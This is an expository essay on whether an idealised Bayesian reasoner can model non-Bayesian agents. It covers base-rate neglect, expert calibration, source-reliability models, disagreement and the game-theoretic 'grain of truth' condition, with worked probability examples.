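# Can a Bayesian agent model a non-Bayesian agent?

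## The question and the terms it uses

A Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner that holds a probability for every hypothesis it considers, revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the best expected result. Few people reason this way for long. Philosophers, economists, game theorists and cognitive scientists have all studied what a Bayesian agent could learn about a non-Bayesian one, and their answers differ.

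In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, published "The Modesty Argument", a blog post about whether two people who know that they disagree should each move toward the other's opinion. A commenter asked, "Can a bayesian agent perfectly model arbitrary non-bayesian agents?" The commenter also asked whether, given a Bayesian model of someone else's non-Bayesian decision system (the whole process that turns a person's prior opinions, evidence and goals into statements and actions), it wouldn't be straightforward to decide which priors to update, and how. The reply was yes, at least to the extent that one can perfectly model "any other bunch of atoms".

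The reply is hard to fault as far as it goes, because someone who reasons badly is still a physical object, and a Bayesian can hold probabilities about physical objects. But nobody models a large bunch of atoms perfectly, so the comparison implies that the Bayesian's model will be quite imperfect, without specifying how imperfect. The follow-up also starts from "given a Bayesian model", when obtaining that model is most of the work.

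### What makes an agent Bayesian

Philosophers call a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, a "credence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences, coherence and conditionalization. Coherence requires that, over a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, credences be non-negative and sum to 1, and that the credence in any proposition equal the total for the possibilities in which it holds. Conditionalization says how credences should change with evidence. The agent sets her credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1. If she was twice as confident in one surviving possibility as in another, she stays twice as confident.

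The credences an agent holds before the evidence in question are her prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use in odds form, which the University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes' rule* sets out for two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

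The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. A patient comes from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3:4, a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%.

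Neither norm determines which prior a reasoner should have. If someone has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black depends on her prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and some coherent priors would make her less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. So a reasoner can draw very strange conclusions from evidence and still be Bayesian in the sense of obeying both norms.

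Beliefs alone do not produce actions. For that the agent also needs utilities, numbers that measure how much she prefers each outcome, and a rule for choosing. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities $U(o)$ of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. She values staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees her 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a Bayesian agent with these numbers takes the umbrella. According to the same entry, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations when it is used to describe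 how people actually choose.

### Ways of not being Bayesian

An agent can be non-Bayesian in its probabilities, in how it revises them, or in how it chooses. These departures differ enough that a model of one is little help in modeling another.

The simplest case is incoherence. A football fan is 75% confident that her team will win on Saturday and, when someone asks her separately, 30% confident that it won't. Her credences sum to 1.05. If she will pay in proportion to her confidence, she will buy a ticket worth $100 on a win for $75 and a ticket worth $100 on anything else for $30. She has spent $105 and will collect exactly $100 whatever happens. (The figures are those of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy; the fan is an illustration.)

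Other people have coherent opinions but revise them badly. If the patient with the positive test forgets that four in five people in his population are healthy and goes by the test alone, he will read the likelihood ratio of 3 as odds of 3:1 and conclude that he is 75% likely to be sick. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. A different patient, reluctant to let one test change his mind, might move from 20% only to 30%, which is called under-reaction, or conservatism. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin 2018), a chapter in a handbook of behavioural economics, surveys such mistakes and treats conservatism and base-rate neglect separately. In odds form, complete base-rate neglect amounts to raising the prior odds to the power zero, which turns 1:4 into 1:1. The under-reacting patient behaves roughly as if he had taken the square root of the likelihood ratio,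 using 1.73 instead of 3. The correct answer is 43%, and here the two errors push the estimate away from it in opposite directions.

Departures from Bayesian reasoning are harder to call mistakes when they result from limits on computation. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (2011) observes that the calculations required of agents in a fully rational Bayesian model can very quickly become intractable. Modellers usually respond by assuming bounded rationality, where agents still optimise, but over a restricted set of choices or while disregarding some of their information. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) describes an agent that can search an infinite space of probability models but has access to only two at any moment, the current one and a comparison. A commuter does something similar when she weighs her usual route against only one alternative.

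An agent can use Bayes' rule without being fully Bayesian. The simulated agents in *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates* (2008) update their opinions with the rule, but they assume a fixed likelihood. A fully rational agent would have to test different likelihoods and work out how its neighbours form their opinions. The paper therefore describes the simulated agents as using heuristics.

An agent who avoids unknown odds departs from Bayesianism in how she chooses. Suppose a woman can have $100 if a fair coin lands heads, or $100 if a wrestler she has never heard of wins tonight. She prefers the coin, and she still prefers it when the other bet pays $100 if the wrestler doesn't win. If she were maximising expected utility and cared only about the money, her first choice would mean she thought the wrestler's chance of winning was below one half, and her second would mean she thought his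 chance of not winning was below one half. No single probability satisfies both. Whether she has made an error is open to dispute, so a non-Bayesian agent may not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory captures all rational preferences.

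A Bayesian observer can use Bayes' rule to model a reasoner with any of these habits. Suppose the observer has two equally likely hypotheses about a doctor, the first that she combines test results with base rates correctly and the second that she ignores base rates. When asked about the patient above, the doctor answers "about 75%". If that answer is ten times as probable under the second hypothesis, the odds move from 1:1 to 10:1 in favour of the second hypothesis, and the observer can discount the doctor's future estimates accordingly. This case is as straightforward as the 2006 commenter supposed because somebody had already written down two hypotheses, one of which was right, and attached a likelihood to each.

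### Three things "model" can mean

The doctor example also conflates several tasks that the word "model" covers. An observer may want to predict what the other agent will do, infer the beliefs and goals behind its behaviour, or use its words and actions only as evidence about the world.

Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, treat all three within one formal system and illustrate it with an invented international crisis. The United States has a vaccine against anthrax but has never run controlled tests of it, while Iraq may have. Buying anthrax makes sense for Iraq only if it has found the vaccine ineffective. To build a missile to carry the anthrax, Iraq would have to use an old plant that is prone to fires visible to American satellites. American analysts begin with a probability of 0.8 that the vaccine works. Then a satellite detects a fire,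 which is strong evidence that Iraq is building the missile. Building it would be irrational without anthrax, and buying anthrax implies that Iraq has found the vaccine ineffective, so the analysts lower their probability that the vaccine works.

The system can also compute probabilities about Iraq's beliefs. In the example, the probability that Iraq is at least 80% sure of causing medium or high American casualties is 0.16, and it rises to 0.8 if the vaccine is ineffective.

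Prediction, recovery of beliefs and extraction of information coincide here because of Milch and Koller's assumptions. Iraq is a perfect probabilistic reasoner and acts rationally. Both countries start from the same prior, so any difference in their beliefs comes from different observations. In the basic version each side also knows Iraq's utilities, though the system can handle some uncertainty about them. Milch and Koller say they would like to relax the assumption of perfect reasoning, and much of the result depends on it. If Iraqi officials had bought the anthrax for prestige, without looking at any test, the analysts could have learned nothing about the vaccine from the fire.

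Without such assumptions, the observer can succeed at one of the three tasks and fail at the other two. Suppose his neighbour carries an umbrella every day. He can predict her behaviour almost perfectly, but he can't tell whether she overestimates the chance of rain, hates getting wet, or carries the umbrella out of habit. He also learns nothing about the weather from seeing the umbrella, because she is as likely to carry it on a dry day as on a wet one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

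Now suppose she carries it on 90% of the days that turn out wet and 30% of the days that stay dry, and that one day in five is wet. Seeing the umbrella raises the observer's probability of rain from 20% to 43%, exactly as the medical test did. He doesn't need to know whether she took it because of a good forecast or an aching knee. But he now predicts her behavior poorly. She takes the umbrella on 42% of mornings, so if he has only the base rate of rain to go on, his best guess each morning is that she will leave it, and he is wrong on about two days in five.

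Suppose finally that he knows she believes there is a 60% chance of rain, and knows that she likes being dry with free hands best and getting wet least. He still cannot predict whether she will take the umbrella. With the utilities in the earlier example, she takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second set of utilities that ranks the outcomes in the same order: 8 for dry with free hands, 4 for dry with the umbrella and 2 for wet. With these, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she leaves it behind. He could predict her choice if he knew her exact utilities, but only by also assuming that she maximises expected utility.

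### Five views and where they part

Writers on the problem have taken five broad views, which often concern different tasks among these three.

- Another reasoner is one more source of evidence. In the example in *Timeless Modesty?*, Alice should do a regular Bayesian update on Bob's beliefs, which may be rational or may not.
- No prior can cover every reasoner, so the true decision system may lie outside all of the observer's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), connects this obstacle with the predicament of agents that are themselves part of the physical world.
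- Agents who model one another can come to predict one another if their priors meet a special condition, despite the regress in which each must model how the other models it.
- Behaviour does not reveal an agent's prior, because different combinations of beliefs, goals and decision rules lead to the same actions.
- Assumptions about how an agent errs make its beliefs recoverable from what it does. A related model in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) infers beliefs from actions, and one of its rivals there is a cruder observer that expects agents always to move physically closer to their goals and so ignores detours to pick up keys.

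These views disagree on three points. The first is how much an observer must know about the other agent's information before it can draw definite conclusions from that agent's opinions or actions. The second is whether any behaviour could show that an agent is not Bayesian, since a sufficiently odd prior might account for it. The third is how much worse off an observer is when it reasons correctly from a wrong model of the other agent.

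## The view that another reasoner is one more source of evidence

Someone who knows that a thermometer always reads five degrees too high can subtract five and learn as much from it as from an accurate one. The same may be true of people, including people who reason badly. To update on a statement, an observer needs only to know how likely the speaker was to make it under each hypothesis. The calculation is the same even if the speaker has incoherent probabilities or none.

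This is a strong argument for answering the 2006 question "yes, in principle". Any decision system, however irrational, is more likely to make some statements than others in given circumstances, and the observer uses only those differences in likelihood.

Write $w$ for a state of the world, $s$ for the statement and $t$ for the speaker's type, meaning one full hypothesis about her information, her beliefs and her decision system. The speaker responds to some piece of evidence $e$ about the world, so the observer has to sum over the evidence she might have seen:

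$$P(s \mid w,t) = \sum_{e} P(s \mid e,t)\,P(e \mid w,t)$$

The factor $P(e \mid w,t)$ is the chance that a speaker of this type comes across the evidence, and $P(s \mid e,t)$ is the chance that the evidence leads her to make the statement. The effects of biases, superstitions and arithmetic errors are all included in $P(s \mid e,t)$.

### A doctor whose method the observer knows

Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test for it comes back positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A doctor who ignores base rates sees a positive result and says the patient is 90% likely to be ill. The observer hasn't seen the result, but he knows how this doctor thinks. She says "90%" after a positive result and "10%" after a negative one, so he can infer the result from her statement. He multiplies the prior odds of 1:99 by the likelihood ratio of 9 and gets 1:11, a probability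 of 8.3%.

Her mistake does not make his estimate less accurate. If he knew that she said "Tuesday" after every positive test and "Thursday" after every negative one, he would still arrive at 8.3%. He would be worse off with a doctor who told every patient not to worry, because he could not work out which result she had seen. An observer can correct for a bias he knows about, as long as he can still tell from the speaker's words what evidence she saw.

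### Experts, forecasters and thermometers

Decision analysts worked out the theory in the 1970s to determine what a decision maker should believe after consulting an expert. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, claimed to give the first theory of this problem wholly consistent with the subjectivist view of probability. The decision maker expresses what he knows about the expert as probabilities, then uses Bayesian inference to incorporate the expert's opinion into his own.

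Three years later Morris, in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), proved a rule for one expert who gives a probability distribution for a continuous quantity. If the expert is calibrated, the observer should multiply the expert's probabilities by his own prior and rescale the products so that they sum to 1. On a yes-or-no question, the same method turns the doctor's 90% into the correct 8.3%, because the products are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for yes and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for no, and 0.009 is 8.3% of their sum. But the answer would be badly wrong if the doctor had already allowed for the base rate, because the observer would be counting it twice. The observer therefore has to know what has already gone into the expert's number before he can use the rule.

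The statistician Dennis Lindley, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the decision analyst Rex Brown extended the approach to experts whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978), they imagine a meteorologist who gives a 0.4 chance of rain on the first day, a 0.8 chance of rain on the second day if the first is wet, and a 0.2 chance of rain on both. To be consistent, the last figure would have to be 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8). They also give a real example, in which one of them estimated the chances that another would die of various causes, and the figures summed to 0.95 rather than 1.

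They describe two things an investigator might do with such numbers. He can try to estimate the coherent probabilities that the subject "really" holds behind them, or he can skip that step and use the numbers as data about the world. For the second task he needs only

$$p(A \mid q) \propto p(q \mid A)\,p(A)$$

where $A$ is the event and $q$ is whatever the subject said. The investigator must be coherent, but $q$ can be any set of numbers.

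Lindley and colleagues also show how far the right response can be from taking a forecaster at her word. They work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where 0 means a probability of one half. Suppose that the forecaster's stated log-odds average $\mu_1$ when the event is going to happen and $\mu_2$ when it isn't, and that in both cases they scatter around the average in a bell curve with variance $v$. After some rearrangement of their result, the investigator's new log-odds are

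$$\ln O(A \mid q) = \ln O(A) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{v}\left(q-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)$$

The fraction in front of the bracket measures how well the forecaster tells the two situations apart. If it is zero, the investigator ignores her. If it is negative, because she tends to give higher odds when the event isn't coming, his probability falls as hers rises. In one numerical example, the averages are 1 and −1, the variance is 1.25 and the investigator starts at 50%. Her forecasts are closer to 50% than her record warrants, so when she says 67%, he should believe 75%, and when she says 82%, he should believe 92%. He should adopt her figure unchanged only if the fraction equals 1 and his prior log-odds equal the midpoint of her two averages. Lindley and colleagues knew of no simple interpretation for that combination.

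With several experts, the observer also needs to know how their errors are related. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a product formula for experts whose opinions are independent given whether the event occurs. Suppose two Bayesian doctors know the 1% base rate and have run separate tests, each 891 times as likely to be positive for an ill patient as for a healthy one. Each doctor says "90%". Together they should make the observer 99.99% sure, because each doctor's figure already accounts for the low base rate, which the observer should count only once. A weighted average of their opinions could never exceed 90%. Genest and Schervish show that a linear formula of the averaging kind can still follow from Bayes' theorem if the observer has specified only the mean of the distribution of the experts' opinions and wants a rule that meets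 a certain consistency condition. Averaging can therefore be sensible when the observer has specified very little about the experts.

Philosophers arrived at similar ideas through the problem of disagreement. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) starts with complete deference. A person treats a weather forecaster as an "expert" if, on learning that her probability for rain is 60%, he adopts the same probability. If he knows something that she doesn't, he should treat her as a "guru" and adopt the probability she would have if she knew it too. For example, suppose a man has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain. Her forecast is a reasonable response to her evidence, but he should believe what she would believe if someone told her about the seeding.

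Elga thinks that such complete deference is rarely appropriate. If the forecaster is drunk, the observer should defer to her judgement only in part. If she announces that it will rain aubergines tomorrow, he should conclude that she has gone mad. The whole approach fits what White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, calls treating someone as a thermometer, which means using their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. White also asks whether we should treat our own beliefs this way. That question becomes important once the observer uses his own beliefs about the facts to judge how reliable other people are.

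### A doctor whose method the observer does not know

The forecaster and the aubergines illustrate a point the first doctor left out, that a statement can change the observer's opinion of the speaker as well as of the world. The observer has to revise both opinions together.

Suppose that he cannot tell which of two doctors he is talking to. One is the doctor who ignores base rates. The other is a Bayesian with a much better test, positive for 89.1% of the ill and only 0.1% of the healthy. After a positive result the Bayesian doctor also says "90%", and for her patients the figure is right. The observer considers the two equally likely, and sees no connection between which doctor it is and whether the patient is ill. Out of 200,000 consultations, half with each doctor, he would expect to hear "90%" this often:

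| Who says "90%" | Patient ill | Patient healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who ignores base rates | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Bayesian doctor | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Either doctor | 1,791 | 9,999 | 11,790 |

When he hears "90%", he raises his probability that the patient is ill from 1% to 1,791 in 11,790, or 15.2%. He also lowers his probability that the doctor is Bayesian from 50% to 990 in 11,790, or 8.4%, because a careless doctor says "90%" about eleven times as often as a Bayesian one. He has learned this about her reasoning without seeing her make a mistake.

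The observer has to revise his opinions of the doctor and the patient together. The patient's chance of being ill is 8.3% if the doctor is careless and 90% if she is Bayesian. After she speaks, the observer gives these two possibilities weights of 91.6% and 8.4%, so the patient's overall chance of being ill is 15.2%. If he kept the equal weights he held before she spoke, he would get about 49%, which is more than three times too high.

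Before the statement, the observer treated the patient's illness and the doctor's type as independent. Afterwards they are linked, so later news about one changes his view of the other. If a further examination confirms the illness, his probability that the doctor is Bayesian returns to 891 in 1,791, or 49.7%. If it rules the illness out, the probability falls to 99 in 9,999, or 1%. Both types of doctor raise the alarm for about nine in ten ill patients, so a correct alarm is almost no evidence of which doctor he has, whereas a false alarm is a hundred times as likely to come from the careless one.

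The commenter in 2006 asked which priors the Bayesian should update. In this example he has just one, a joint prior over the world and the doctor's type, and he revises all of it at once:

$$P(w,t \mid s) \propto P(s \mid w,t)\,P(w,t)$$

His beliefs about the patient and about the doctor are summaries of the same distribution. When a statement surprises him, the likelihoods determine how much it counts against his beliefs about the world and how much against the speaker, so he doesn't have to decide that separately.

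The same reasoning applies when the source is a computer program. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà (2026) consider a clinician who consults a statistical model trained on past patients. She believes that all of those patients received treatment and that treated patients usually survive six to twelve months. The model predicts two months for a new patient who seems ordinary. She might conclude that some past patients went untreated, in which case treatment could still help this one, or that the treatment works less well than she thought, in which case withholding it may be better. Nyberg and colleagues formalise her as a Bayesian with a joint prior over the effect of treatment, the characteristics of past patients, and how doctors treated them. She updates on a single prediction and then chooses the treatment with the better expected result.

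Because the two questions are linked, a mistake about one can also cause a mistake about the other. In simulations with a model trained on 1,000 past patients, Nyberg and colleagues found that one misaligned prior belief could be enough to make patients' outcomes worse than if the clinician had never seen the prediction, even though she reasoned perfectly. If she is too sure about how the past patients were treated, she will follow Bayes' rule and change her mind about the drug instead.

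### Where the likelihoods come from

In the doctor examples, the observer starts with exact probabilities for what each doctor would say. In real life somebody has to supply those probabilities, and this is the most serious practical objection to the view. Lindley and colleagues called it the major obstacle to using their own method, which requires the investigator to judge what the meteorologist would say on days when it will rain and on days when it won't. They admitted that nobody had yet shown that people could provide such judgements for non-trivial problems.

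Weather forecasters are the easy case because they make many forecasts and the outcome of each is soon known. If it rains on only half of the days when a meteorologist gives a two-thirds chance of rain, her 2/3 "actually means 1/2", as Lindley and colleagues put it. An observer can learn this by counting, without a theory of how she thinks. A later paper, *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020), presents a more flexible Bayesian model in which an expert's bias can vary with the true value of the quantity, so that someone might overestimate small values and underestimate large ones.

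A record of past forecasts helps only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. Someone who predicts a war or the outcome of a new kind of operation may have no comparable record. Elga separates the question of how good an advisor is from the question of how to use her opinion once she has been rated, and says he has no substantive answer to the first. He compares its scope to that of asking when evidence supports a hypothesis. One article can reasonably leave out a question that broad, but modelling another reasoner is mostly a matter of answering it.

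There are also far too many likelihoods to write down one by one. A forecaster who answers ten yes-or-no questions to the nearest 10% can give about 26 billion different sets of answers, and an observer who assumed nothing about her would need a probability for every set under each of the 1,024 ways the questions could turn out. So he has to assume some structure. Lindley and colleagues assumed bell curves with constant variance, and they say that they made many of their specific assumptions to keep the assessment manageable. The resulting likelihoods describe a simplified forecaster, and the real one may be different. (Whether any prior could be broad enough to include the real one is a further problem, even for an observer with unlimited patience.)

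Lindley and colleagues report a different difficulty, raised by the decision theorist Simon French. If the observer and the expert have usually agreed in the past, the observer will expect the expert's opinion to be close to his own. His likelihood for what the expert will say then depends on his prior for the event, so the two are no longer separate inputs to Bayes' rule. Lindley and colleagues reply that their model partly allows for such a correlation, and suggest that information the two people share might explain the rest. This reply seems right, within limits. If both have read the same weather map, the observer can include the map in his model and ask what the expert would say given the map, but to do this he needs to know what the expert has read.

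Lindley and colleagues consider the most obvious philosophical objection to be that the observer is assumed to be coherent when nobody else is. They answer that if the observer's probabilities were incoherent too, someone would have to reconcile those first, and so on without end, so the analysis must assume coherence somewhere. This answer is enough for the question of what a Bayesian agent could do. It is less reassuring to a person who wants to follow the method, because he estimates how the doctor thinks with the same sort of mind that the doctor uses to make a diagnosis. He could try treating his own reasoning as another instrument, but *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this approach fails when he is uncertain about what rationality requires.

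### Learning how reliable a source is

An observer who has no track record for a source can put a prior on the source's reliability and revise it as reports come in. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two prominent Bayesian ways of doing this, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and the other by Erik Olsson (2011). The two differ in the kinds of bad source they allow.

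In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, the source is as likely to be reliable as not, and an unreliable source would assert the claim half the time. When the source asserts the claim, the observer's belief in it rises from 10% to 25%, while his trust in the source falls from 50% to 17%. The report is some evidence for the claim and fairly strong evidence that the source is guessing. Trust falls whenever the claim's prior probability is lower than the chance that an unreliable source would assert it.

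When a second source of the same kind independently makes the same claim, the observer's belief in the claim rises to 50% and his trust in the first source recovers to 33%. A third source brings belief in the claim to 75% and trust in each source back to 50%. So an observer who starts with a low opinion of a true claim, and therefore of anyone who makes it, can correct both judgments if the sources are independent, which three people who had read the same press release would not be.

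In Olsson's model, the observer spreads his probability over every value from 0 to 1 for the chance that a source reports the truth. If that chance is below one half, the source is wrong more often than right, so its report is evidence against what it says.

The model also stores the observer's belief in the claim and his trust in the source as two separate numbers, and treats them as independent each time a report arrives. This is simpler than a joint distribution, but it loses the link between them. Suppose a source is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the observer starts with 70% on the higher figure and 50% on some claim. The source makes the claim five times, each time after a fresh look. An observer with a joint distribution goes to 62% after the first report and levels off at 70%, because a source that is usually wrong could produce the same five reports, and he gave that kind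 of source a 30% chance. An observer who stores two separate numbers reaches 97%. Each report raises his trust in the source because he already believes the claim, and that added trust makes the next report raise his belief further, so he counts the earlier reports again.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated this kind of learning in agents that reasoned optimally but did not fully know how good their evidence was. They measured how much misjudging the evidence worsened the agents' performance and compared ways of estimating its quality. These included outcome-based updating, where the agent checks reports against what actually happened, and expectation-based updating, where it checks them against what it already believes.

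They found that agents who misjudged their evidence could nevertheless reach accurate beliefs under some conditions, and that under other conditions no strategy helped. It is easy to see how both can happen. If a source is right 70% of the time and the observer thinks it is right 90% of the time, then seven reports for a claim and three against will make him far too confident, giving him odds of 6,561 to 1 when they should be about 30 to 1. But he will be on the correct side. If instead he thinks the source equally likely to be right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time, and he never finds out what happened, then no number of reports will move him from 50%. (These figures are illustrations and do not come from the simulations.)

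### Grading a source by one's own opinions

Everyone does expectation-based updating to some extent, and in the aubergine example it is obviously correct. But a person who trusts only those who agree with him will seldom learn that he is wrong. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people use what they think of a source to judge its message and also use the message to judge the source. It is hard to say when this becomes circular.

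Elga argues against one version of this view. You and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and at the start you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. Sometimes you disagree about which horse won. If you are 70% confident in each disagreement that you are right, then after many disagreements you will be nearly certain that your record is better than hers, even though nobody has told you the results. Elga calls this absurd, since you have only checked your opinions against themselves. He concludes that your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you had, before thinking about the disputed question, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in those circumstances. So you may favour your own judgment on a hot day if you already believed that your friend can't think straight in hot weather.

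This does not require people to give up every opinion their friends dispute. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and have also discussed related questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann thinks Beth got most of those wrong, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even if she sets aside her own reasoning about it. If Beth has been mistaken often enough on the related questions, learning that she disagrees should make Ann more confident.

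But Beth can say all of this about Ann. Nor is it clear how Ann came to rate Beth so low. If she once considered Beth an equal on the question of souls, then by the argument about the horse races, neither their disagreement over souls nor their later disagreements were evidence against Beth. Ann's low opinion is legitimate only if she had it, or the beliefs that led to it, from the start. In *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, Wilson identifies two unfortunate consequences of Elga's framework that depend on the order in which a person applies the rule and takes in other evidence. An observer who conditions a joint prior on everything he hears avoids this problem, because he reaches the same conclusions whatever the order. But his conclusions about Beth will still depend on what he already thought about souls.

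One can calculate the size of this effect with a joint prior. Carla is 90% sure that speed cameras save lives, and Dan is 10% sure. Both read a new columnist, and both think there is a 70% chance that she is right 80% of the time and a 30% chance that she is wrong 80% of the time. She writes that speed cameras do not save lives. Carla's probability that the columnist is usually right falls to 45%, and Dan's rises to 87%. The columnist then writes that a planned bypass will flood, which Carla and Dan had both thought 50% likely. Carla's probability of flooding falls to 47%, and Dan's rises to 72%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same two columns, but they moved in opposite directions on a question they had agreed about.

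The divergence depends on Carla's willingness to believe that the columnist is worse than chance. Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source can do no worse than guess at random. If Carla and Dan assume the same, both move towards the claim about the bypass, Carla to 66% and Dan to 73%. This suggests that an observer should be slow to conclude that someone is reliably wrong. Such people are unusual, because a person has to be sensitive to the truth to avoid it consistently, and most poor sources are merely noisy. But an observer who rules out the possibility will misread the occasional liar.

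Carla and Dan can also come to agree again if the dispute about cameras is ever settled. Suppose a good study convinces both of them that the cameras do not save lives. Carla remembers why she distrusted the columnist, so her probability that the bypass will flood rises to 74%. Dan's also becomes 74%, since they had differed only on cameras. Had Carla kept a low trust score for the columnist and forgotten the reason for it, the study would have changed only her view of cameras. So the joint prior does not make an error permanent where the outcomes are eventually known. Ann and Beth cannot recover this way, because no study will settle whether human beings have souls.

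## The view that no prior can cover every reasoner

In every calculation about the doctors and the columnist, the observer's hypotheses included the speaker's true type. A Bayesian does very well in that case, even if he initially gave the true hypothesis a very low probability. But the 2006 question was about arbitrary agents, and any prior an observer chooses will exclude some of them.

### What a small prior weight is worth

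Suppose an observer watches his neighbour act day after day. He has a list of strategies she might be following, where a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. He gives strategy $k$ a prior weight $w_k$. If $P_k(x)$ is the probability that strategy $k$ would produce a whole sequence of actions $x$, his own probability for the sequence is the weighted average

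$$M(x)=\sum_k w_k P_k(x)$$

Now suppose she really is following one of these strategies, which has weight $w$ and gives the sequence probability $P(x)$. The other terms in the sum cannot be negative, so $M(x)$ is at least $wP(x)$. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use a general form of this fact, in which the ratio of the true probability to the observer's never exceeds $1/w$. Taking logarithms gives

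$$\ln\frac{1}{M(x)}-\ln\frac{1}{P(x)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The two terms on the left are log losses. A forecaster's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, and his losses on successive days add up. So the inequality limits how much worse the observer can do, in total, than someone who knew the neighbour's strategy from the start. If he gave her strategy a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, the limit is 13.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over all time. Over 1,000 days, that is an average of at most 0.014 nats a day.

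If she never randomises, the bound means that the probabilities the observer gives to her actual actions must multiply to at least $2^{-20}$, so he can give her action a probability of one half or less on at most 20 days in total. This holds whether or not she is Bayesian. For example, if she chooses her lunch by horoscope and the observer's list includes that habit, he will soon predict her lunch.

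### The grain of truth

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to what the other agents really do. The phrase comes from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which studies players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows his own payoffs, sees what everyone did in earlier rounds, and maximises his expected payoff, giving later rounds somewhat less weight. If every player's prior has a grain of truth, Bayesian updating eventually leads them all to predict future play accurately. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

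The theorem's prediction result doesn't require the opponents to be rational, because the grain of truth is enough. "Accurately" here means with the right probabilities, so a 50% forecast is accurate against someone who tosses a fair coin, and it is the best possible one.

It also means accuracy only about what actually happens in the game. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, points out that a player's forecasts of how an opponent would respond to an untried move can remain badly wrong forever. A shopkeeper might predict his rival's price correctly every day for thirty years and still be wrong about what she would do if he cut his own, because he has never cut it.

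The condition is easy to meet with one observer and one opponent, since the observer only has to put the opponent's strategy on his list. It is much harder to meet when both players are learning, because each must list the other's strategy, which is itself a best response to the other's list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small case in which both players meet it. They repeat a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until her opponent defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any prior over these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth.

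If the players also allow for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list. Against tit-for-tat, a player can do better by going back to cooperating after a defection, and none of the original strategies ever does this.

### An agent who does the opposite

A counting argument shows that no prior can give every strategy positive weight. The weights sum to 1, so at most ten strategies can have a weight of one tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a weight of one hundredth or more, and so on. All the strategies with positive weight therefore fit on a numbered list, which may be infinite. But no such list can hold every strategy that ignores the opponent and plays a fixed series of heads and tails, because the binary digits of each number between 0 and 1 give such a series, and no list contains all those numbers.

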